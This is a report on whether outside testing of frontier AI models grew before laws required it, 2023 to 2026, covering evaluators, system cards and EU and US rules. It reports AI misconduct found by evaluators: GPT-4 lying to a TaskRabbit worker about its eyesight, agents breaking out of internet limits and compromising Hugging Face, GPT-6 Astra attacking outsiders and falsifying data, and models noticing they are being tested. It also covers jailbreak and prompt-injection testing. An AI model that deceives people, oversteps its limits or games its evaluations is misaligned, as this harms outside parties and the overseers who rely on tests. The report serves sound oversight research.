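# Whether outside testing of frontier AI models grew before the law required it, 2023 to 2026

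## What is an external pre-deployment evaluation, and where is it recorded?

An external pre-deployment evaluation is a test that an organisation other than the developer runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the public can use it. Testers examine what the model can do (for example, write working attack code or guide a beginner through growing a pathogen), how it behaves without close supervision, and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. This report covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few companies that train them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers.

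A developer first trains a frontier model on a very large body of text, saving copies (checkpoints) along the way. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and adds filters around it. An outside tester may get any of these versions, often one that differs from the version the public later uses.

Since 2023, some frontier developers have let outsiders test their models, and for most of that time no law required it. People tend to conflate the claim that this testing came before the law with the claim that it happened because of the law or because companies expected one. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

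### The testing of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model, describes the company's safety work in between. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, who probed early versions of the model in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested the narrower question of whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources without human help.

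ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs.

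In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes described how her team at ARC tested the model. They imagined the easiest way an AI system might take over, picked out the hardest steps, had the model try them and watched how it failed. Then they asked whether slightly better tools would have helped it succeed, supplied those tools and tried again. OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), so the researchers imitated the effect by hand, sometimes choosing the best of several outputs or correcting a made-up fact before letting the model continue. Even with that help, GPT-4 made mistakes. For instance, it could plan a detailed phishing campaign but would send the email before building the website it linked to.

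ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI published this finding with two reservations. First, ARC did not have access to the final model, which had a longer context window and solved some problems better, and these improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. Second, a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI began selling the model before ARC had done either.

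The card's best-known passage concerns a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. METR's *The TaskRabbit example*, a later and fuller account by the same team, formerly called ARC Evals, adds details that OpenAI's account leaves out. The model had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed. At one point the model proposed to delegate the puzzle to a copy of itself, and the researcher deleted that step and wrote in a hint to go back to the worker. The model came up with the lie about its eyesight itself, but the puzzle had timed out by the time the answer came back, and the researcher ended the run. In a fuller study of the same abilities, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents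 on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave no such hints and stepped in only to get past the model's refusals.

### Five kinds of outside scrutiny

OpenAI classified ARC's work as "expert red teaming". Some readers mistook it for an audit, and the team corrected them in a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The post described the work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of it, the team had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally committed to consider the results when deciding on release. Any count of outside tests depends on distinguishing audits from red teaming, informal pilots and research collaborations.

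In the strict sense, an external evaluation is one in which an outside organisation applies its own methods to the model and reaches its own conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists this as the first of three forms of third-party work. ARC's test of GPT-4 fits this description, although it was informal.

Red teaming by recruited experts gives the developer more control, because the developer picks the experts, collects their reports and writes up the results. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts for GPT-4 favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and favoured the concerns of academics and AI firms. The company now treats a gentler variant separately, in which specialists try the model on their own problems and fill in a survey; before GPT-5's release, a panel scored how much a version without refusals would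 help a novice in biology. "Red teaming" can also mean the technique of attacking a system as an adversary would, which organisations use in their own evaluations.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests and may never use the model themselves. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for declining others. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, classifies such reviews as "confirmation", separately from tests that use independent methods.

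Government institutes run much the same tests as private evaluators, but they can also draw on classified information about weapons and hostile states. They are not licensing authorities, and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too new for an evaluation to certify any system as safe.

An audit checks whether a company follows the law or its own published promises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define it in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They write that full auditing of frontier developers did not yet exist at the end of 2025, but they count one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the term more loosely, for any formalised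 evaluation of a model.

In this report's count, an external pre-deployment evaluation is a test of the model itself by an outside organisation, whether a charity, company or state. The count includes ARC's work on GPT-4 but not the work of the 50 experts. Reviews of methods and audits should be counted separately.

### The main evaluators

Six organisations turn up again and again:

- METR, the former ARC Evals, became an independent non-profit in December 2023. It studies what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can do without human help. METR takes no money from AI companies but does use large amounts of free model access.
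- Apollo Research tests for scheming, meaning that a model deceives its overseers or covertly pursues aims they did not give it.
- SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. One of its tools is an exam in practical virology.
- Irregular, earlier called Pattern Labs, tests skill at cyberattack, for example in simulated networks.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models for the British government since November 2023, at first as the AI Safety Institute. It covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards.
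- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, does similar work for the American government.

### Where the tests leave a trace

No public register of these tests exists. Public information about them comes from developers, from third parties who compile developers' disclosures, and from the evaluators.

The developer's own record is the system card (some companies call it a "model card" or "model report"), which is published with a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Cards are the nearest thing to a continuous series, and they are dated close to the release. But the developer controls how the testing is described, as the TaskRabbit episode shows. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported outside testing without naming the testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the findings. Brundage and colleagues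 found that such gaps are common, though several of them work for METR or Apollo Research and have a stake in the matter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how developers report their chemical and biological tests and found weaknesses in every document it covered, including missing examples of the test material. A card that mentions an outside test is fair evidence that the test took place, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that there was no test.

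Trackers compare companies with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers one leading model from each of eight developers. The institute also surveyed the companies, and their answers supplied some missing information. xAI, for example, replied that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok-4, but did not name a tester. The entry for Meta's Llama 4 and for two of the three Chinese models is "Not Mentioned". Such a table is useful for comparing companies at one moment but is poor evidence of a trend, and any information in it that goes beyond published documents relies on the companies' word. An earlier tally, the 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, used only public information, so it could miss any test that neither the developer nor the tester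 had disclosed.

Evaluators' own reports are the best source on what the testers did. METR keeps a dated list of its model evaluations and marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The second label appears only on reports about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The dates are those of the reports, and a partnership does not necessarily mean that METR tested the model before release. Its report on GPT-4o, for example, is from August 2024, three months after the model came out. Contracts also limit what evaluators may publish. The excerpts that OpenAI has released require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and they class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, it has removed.

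### Number, depth and timing

"More testing" can mean at least three things, and they need not move together.

The number of outside evaluations in the record depends heavily on the unit counted. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside testers for GPT-5, which is one case if we count models and nine if we count testers. One of the nine is a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Unnamed testers, such as Google DeepMind's, can be included in a count by model but not in a count by tester.

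The depth of an evaluation is how much access the evaluator has to the model, how much information they get about it, and how much freedom they have to publish. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read the replies. Grey-box access includes some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets the evaluator inspect and modify everything. Ten black-box tests may reveal less than one test that includes fine-tuning, and the number of tests could rise while their depth stays flat or falls.

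Timing mainly refers to the testing window, which runs from an evaluator's first access to the end of its work. The AI Security Institute estimates that automated question sets take only a few days, while the most thorough tests take several weeks. It also matters whether "before release" means before public release or before internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had rolled it out widely to its own staff. Barnes argued in 2023 that using a model inside a laboratory could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone, and that the evaluation should happen before a developer builds a much larger model.

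On these measures, the GPT-4 test was one evaluation by one organisation. It was shallow because ARC had black-box access to several early versions, without fine-tuning, access to the final model or the right to publish. Its timing is unknown because OpenAI's account of ARC's work gives no start or end date.

### Before the law, and because of it

Showing that testing came before the law requires the date of the test and the date a binding obligation took effect. An obligation is binding if breaching it carries a legal penalty. ARC's testing of GPT-4 clearly qualifies, because OpenAI had no binding obligation to admit outside testers in March 2023. OpenAI said it invited ARC because of the danger of models that seek power.

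Dates alone cannot show whether a law caused companies to test, because that depends on what they would have done without it. A company may start testing a year before a legal duty applies because it expects the duty, or a month after the deadline for unrelated reasons. Better evidence would be a change that follows the passage of a bill and appears mainly in the companies and kinds of testing the bill covers, or a contract or policy that cites the law as the reason for testing. Even then, testing could have increased after the bill passed because a government requested it without legal force, new models were more dangerous, something went wrong, or customers wanted reassurance. A law that requires disclosure could also increase the number of reported tests without changing the number of actual tests.

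Outside testing can also influence the law. Brundage and colleagues point out that early habits of access and disclosure shape what later rules can realistically require.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* lists a government mandate as one of six factors that would decide whether METR expanded its outside testing, along with companies' willingness and METR's own ability to hire. In a comment under the 2024 blog post, a SecureBio employee wrote that without a mandate, access was up to the individual labs.

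## Which laws require outside evaluation, and from what date?

ARC tested GPT-4 before the United States or the European Union had any binding rules for frontier models. Both now have some, but these rules do not always require outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) states that third-party evaluations now appear in regulatory requirements, citing a European code and an Illinois statute. The code commits its signatories to having outsiders test their models. The statute requires developers to describe how they use outsiders and to hire an auditor, but the auditor might never access a model.

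Lawmakers have written four different duties into these texts:

- **Reporting one's own tests.** The developer must tell a government or the public how it assessed a model and what it found.
- **Disclosing outside involvement.** The developer must state whether, or how far, outsiders took part. It can comply by answering "not at all".
- **Outside evaluation.** The developer must have an independent organisation test the model.
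- **Compliance audit.** The developer must hire an outsider to check whether it follows the law and its own safety framework, the published policy on how it handles severe risks.

A law obliges a company to do what OpenAI did with ARC only if it requires outside evaluation before a model's release.

### The US executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that threshold. California later adopted the same threshold, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

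The order gave the department 90 days to impose these duties, so they took effect in early 2024. Their legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that makes wilful refusal to supply information a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

The order required companies to report their own tests. A company that had used outside testers would have had to report their relevant results too, but the order did not require outside testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. For the next six months, no federal or EU law in force required frontier developers to report even their own safety tests.

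### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The strictest, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Under Article 55, a developer must evaluate such a model by state-of-the-art methods, test it adversarially, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. The Act itself allows either the developer or an outside party to do the testing. Its documentation rules refer to internal "and/or" external adversarial testing, and the developer must describe either kind in documents it keeps available to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not require the developer to publish these descriptions.

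The rule on outside evaluation is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapter is the most detailed official text on outside evaluation among the measures discussed here. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own. Signatories must complete the full risk assessment, including these external evaluations, before placing the model on the market. Lighter tests during development do not have to meet the same standard, so a company could use a model internally for months before any outsider saw it and still comply with the Code.

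The commitment applies to each risk separately. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. A biology evaluation by SecureBio would therefore not meet the commitment for cyberattack.

Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, adequate information security and, if they are to see trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement. Appendix 3.4 sets out what signatories owe their own testing teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outsiders:

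- access suited to the task, including, where appropriate, the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), relevant training data and earlier test results;
- computing power, staff and engineering support;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests.

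The Code gives 20 business days or more as an example of adequate time for most risks and most kinds of test. This is guidance, and a signatory could defend a shorter period for a simple, familiar test. The period covers everything from designing the test to analysing the results, so an evaluator with ready-made tests may need less time. Appendix 3.5 uses the same figure separately, as an example of how long a company might keep a public call for evaluators open.

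That public call is part of one of two exceptions. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, promptly notified the candidates it identified and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release. This exception may matter most for manipulation, which none of METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular specialises in.

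The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, and the developer must know it well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model could often qualify, but a new flagship usually should not, although the Code lets developers disregard minor capability gains that do not materially raise the risk.

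Developers record all this in a Model Report, which they give to the AI Office by the time of release or, with its agreement, up to 15 business days later. The report must describe the access and resources given to outside evaluators, explain the choice of evaluator and include any available reports by them. If no outsider took part, the company must show which exception applied. These reports would contain much of the information about the depth and timing of testing that system cards leave out, but signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

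In a separate commitment for the period after release, signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models and to versions with fewer safeguards. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms give evaluators more freedom than ARC had with GPT-4, but they do not cover testing before deployment.

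### Why the Code binds only indirectly

No company has to sign the Code. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter call it "a voluntary tool" that specifies "a way of complying" with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission by other means and has not promised to use outside evaluators.

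Even a signatory can be fined only for breaching the Act. A signatory that releases a new flagship model without any outside evaluation, when neither exception applies, breaks its commitment and can no longer point to the Code as proof of compliance. To fine it, though, the Commission would still have to show that the company's own testing fell short of Article 55 or that it had breached some other duty in the Act. The company could reply that Article 55 does not mention outsiders. While the Code was still in draft, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, made much the same argument, urging the drafters to make clear that external assessment was voluntary because the Act "allows for either internal or external testing".

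The Act requires "state of the art" evaluation, so if nearly every leading developer uses outside evaluators, the Commission could still argue that testing without them falls below that standard. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. No public case has yet tested either point. For now, the Code is best read as a strong expectation backed by a binding law, rather than a binding obligation itself.

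### What the EU has enforced

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have a two-year grace period, until 2 August 2027, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

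A later change to the Act has caused some confusion about these dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the AI Omnibus, to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the proposal was under negotiation, noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The final version delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed both dates and the August start for general-purpose models on 30 July.

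The AI Office has moved cautiously. Shortly before its powers began, the Commission said in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) that most of the relevant developers had signed the Code. Informal "technical compliance dialogues" would remain the office's first tool, and it might use its formal powers where talks were not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the office, and so has seen the process first-hand.

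In the autumn the Commission began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In one case, OpenAI models got round the limits on their internet access during internal testing and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. If the Act applied only to models already on the market, the Commission would have little power to require outside evaluation before then. By late November the Commission had put questions to both companies, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that formal investigations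 could open before the end of the month. The reported concern is the break-ins, not any failure to bring in outside evaluators.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a large model, be able to shut the model down, and assess its risks and add safeguards before release. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said he agreed that safety protocols were necessary but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a lighter bill, SB 53.

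An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose much more about outside assessments than it does now. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, summarises the bill as it stood on 8 July. Developers would have had to publish the results of any risk assessment by a contracted third party, "the time and extent of predeployment access" they had given it, whether it was independent, and any limits they had placed on its work or on what it could tell the public. The committee also proposed that, from 2030, outside auditors check each year whether companies were following their own safety protocols. It chose that date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

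Neither provision is in the law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Losing the access clause matters more here than losing the audits, because the clause would have required developers to publish their evaluators' testing windows from the start of 2026. The law does require large developers to publish a "transparency report" for each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and stating the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A large developer is one with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers several topics, including their use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

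A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply with that last requirement by saying so. The July draft would have required developers to describe "the extent to which, and how" they would use third parties, which plainly allowed the answer "we will not". The enacted wording is less explicit, but the transparency report must still state the extent of outsiders' involvement, which makes sense only if the extent can be zero.

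SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Even at its lowest, the EU's maximum fine is more than ten times that. A company violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published framework, so promising outside testing there would make a voluntary practice enforceable. But the leading developers have worded their promises so carefully that a breach would be hard to prove. Charnock and colleagues document that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for work with third parties "when available and feasible".

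The legislature chose this approach deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The report is favorable to the law but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

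### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state overhauled it in early 2026 to bring it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds substantially the same core duties in California, New York and Illinois: a published framework, transparency reports and incident reports. On that reading, New York will add a second duty to disclose outside involvement, but its law does not require audits.

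Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 1 January 2028. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the change as a move from transparency to independent verification. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework, like the audit, starts a year later. It is unclear when the transparency reports must start. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text, which preceded the final version, gives no separate date for them, which suggests 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists them among the duties that begin in 2028. Either way, the reports' summaries of risk assessments and of evaluators' involvement depend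 on the framework, which the state does not require until 2028.

Under the engrossed text, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

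*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) confirms the main terms of the signed act, including penalties on the same scale as New York's for a company that fails to have the audit done. The audit covers compliance, and the act does not require the auditor to run its own tests. If a company's framework said that it would ask outsiders to test for biological risk, the auditor should check that it had done so, but without such a promise the auditor would have nothing to check on that point.

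Under the Illinois text, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can bring in evaluators before its transparency report is due.

### The duties year by year

The table shows which duties these American and European measures imposed on 31 December of each year.

| Duty | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report one's own tests | US order signed, duty not yet in effect | US, to the federal government | EU, to the AI Office; no fines possible yet | EU, with fines; California, to the public |
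| Disclose outside involvement | None | None | EU, to the AI Office; no fines possible yet | EU, with fines; California, to the public |
| Have outsiders evaluate the model | None | None | EU, only as a commitment by signatories of the Code | EU, only as a commitment by signatories of the Code, now with fines for breaching the Act behind it |
| Have outsiders audit compliance | None | None | None | None; Illinois from January 2028 |

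No US law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to let outsiders test a model before release. California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws already in effect, requires developers only to disclose their use of outside evaluators. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027, but they won't require outside testing before release either. At the federal level, the June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord rely on companies' consent.

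## How many outside evaluations were reported each year, and by which companies?

In 2023 the only named outside evaluator was ARC Evals, which tested models from two companies. By August 2025 OpenAI had nine named outside testers for a single model. Most of the growth in between came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI named almost no new testers. The companies were also releasing models far more often, so the number of tests could rise while the share of releases tested fell. METR's record roughly fits this pattern between 2024 and 2025.

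### OpenAI's releases, model by model

OpenAI has the longest continuous record, beginning with ARC's informal test of GPT-4 in March 2023. It released its next flagship, GPT-4o, in May 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card*, which included outside assessments of dangerous capabilities, in August. METR published a report on the model that month. A forum commentary, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, discusses Apollo Research's assessment of whether the model was capable of scheming. Because OpenAI's card came out three months after the launch, its mention of these assessments does not prove that they took place before the launch.

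OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, and METR published its report on the model the same day. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December. It wrote in the system card that the American and British government institutes had evaluated a version of the model before release, but it did not include their results. METR reported on o1 at the end of January 2025.

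The list of names grew quickly that year. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers and pointed to its o3 card for some of their findings: the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). For GPT-5, in August, there were nine. The Future of Life Institute lists what each of them worked on:

- SecureBio tested for biological risk, with question sets, longer tasks and attempts by hand.
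- Pattern Labs tested skill at attacking networks, evading detection and finding flaws in software.
- METR asked whether the model could automate AI research, replicate itself or sabotage its developer's work.
- Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive actions.
- Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to get round the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training.
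- CAISI and UK AISI tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities as well as safeguards.
- Microsoft's red team covered severe harms, offensive content and effects on users' mental health.

This list includes both measurements of what the model can do and attacks on its safeguards, and the attacks account for part of the increase from five testers to nine. Without Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Microsoft, six testers remain, only one more than for o3.

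Some outside work spans more than one launch. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a post about a product that OpenAI released in July 2025, notes that UK AISI and FAR.AI attacked the product's safeguards, found weaknesses and left OpenAI to fix them. OpenAI describes UK AISI's part as a continuing collaboration that began in May and also covered GPT-5. Counting by launch would therefore record this one project twice.

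### What the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra did

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) names at least five outside evaluators and describes their results at some length.

Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases used previously unknown flaws, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target. On a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and Sol solved six.

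Astra scored 57.8 per cent on SecureBio's virology exam, the highest score SecureBio had recorded so far. It scored about the same as Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens and lower on another biology test. SecureBio also tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, which refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, but also refused slightly more of the harmless ones.

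UK AISI built a new test for this evaluation, a difficult simulated hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The test checked whether Astra would attack outsiders to complete the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by inventing false identities to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Everything outside the exercise was also simulated, and Astra's written reasoning often mentioned this possibility, so UK AISI could not say how far the result would apply to real systems.

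Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo judged that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in over 40 per cent of samples at one high-effort setting and about half at the highest.

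Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model was asked to read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent for Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name in its account, also searched for jailbreaks. None found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

If none of the four unnamed organisations is Gray Swan or another of the named ones, Astra had at least nine outside testers, as GPT-5 did. If they overlap, it may have had fewer. The number of named testers rose steeply from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the GPT-5 and Astra cards give no clear sign of a further rise. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular tested both models, though Irregular had a different name when it tested GPT-5. Several of the Astra results are comparisons with those of an earlier OpenAI model.

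### Releases by the five developers

The table compares selected major releases from OpenAI and the other four companies. It may not name every tester, because developers and trackers can leave some out. "Not shown" means that outsiders evaluated the model, but the records used here do not show whether they did so before release. Many of the entries for METR come from METR's own list of reports, and the entries for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok-4 come from the Future of Life Institute.

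| Model | Released | Outside evaluators reported | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | METR, Apollo Research | Not shown |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | US and UK institutes, METR | Yes for the institutes; not shown for METR |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Yes |
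| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI, Microsoft | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | METR, SecureBio | Not shown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan; four unnamed organisations | Yes |
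| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude, early versions | 2023 | ARC Evals | Yes |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | None found | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | METR | Not shown |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | METR | Not shown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Not shown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | METR | Not shown |
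| **Google DeepMind** | | | |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Unnamed groups | Not shown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | Not shown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Unnamed groups | Yes, before general release |
| **Meta** | | | |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | None mentioned | – |
| **xAI** | | | |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Unnamed | Yes, by xAI's account |

### The gap between 2023 and mid-2024

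Growth was uneven. The 2024 blog post that tallied AI companies' use of external evaluators found almost no such use in the previous year. Its author wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, though many people who worked on AI safety believed it had standing access to new models. The only recent case in the original tally was Google DeepMind sharing a model with UK AISI, which the author judged to be minimal sharing.

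The tally left out red teaming by individuals because it involves far less work than an evaluation organisation's tests. By the author's rough estimate, a recruited expert might spend ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, while the organisation has spent about 10,000 hours developing the tests it brings.

The post's tally was slightly too low because it missed outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had described in a technical report. The author later corrected the post. Groups from universities, civil society and business had tested a February 2024 version of the model for some weeks, and could turn down its safety filters or switch them off. They designed their own methods. Some worked full time and others one to three days a week.

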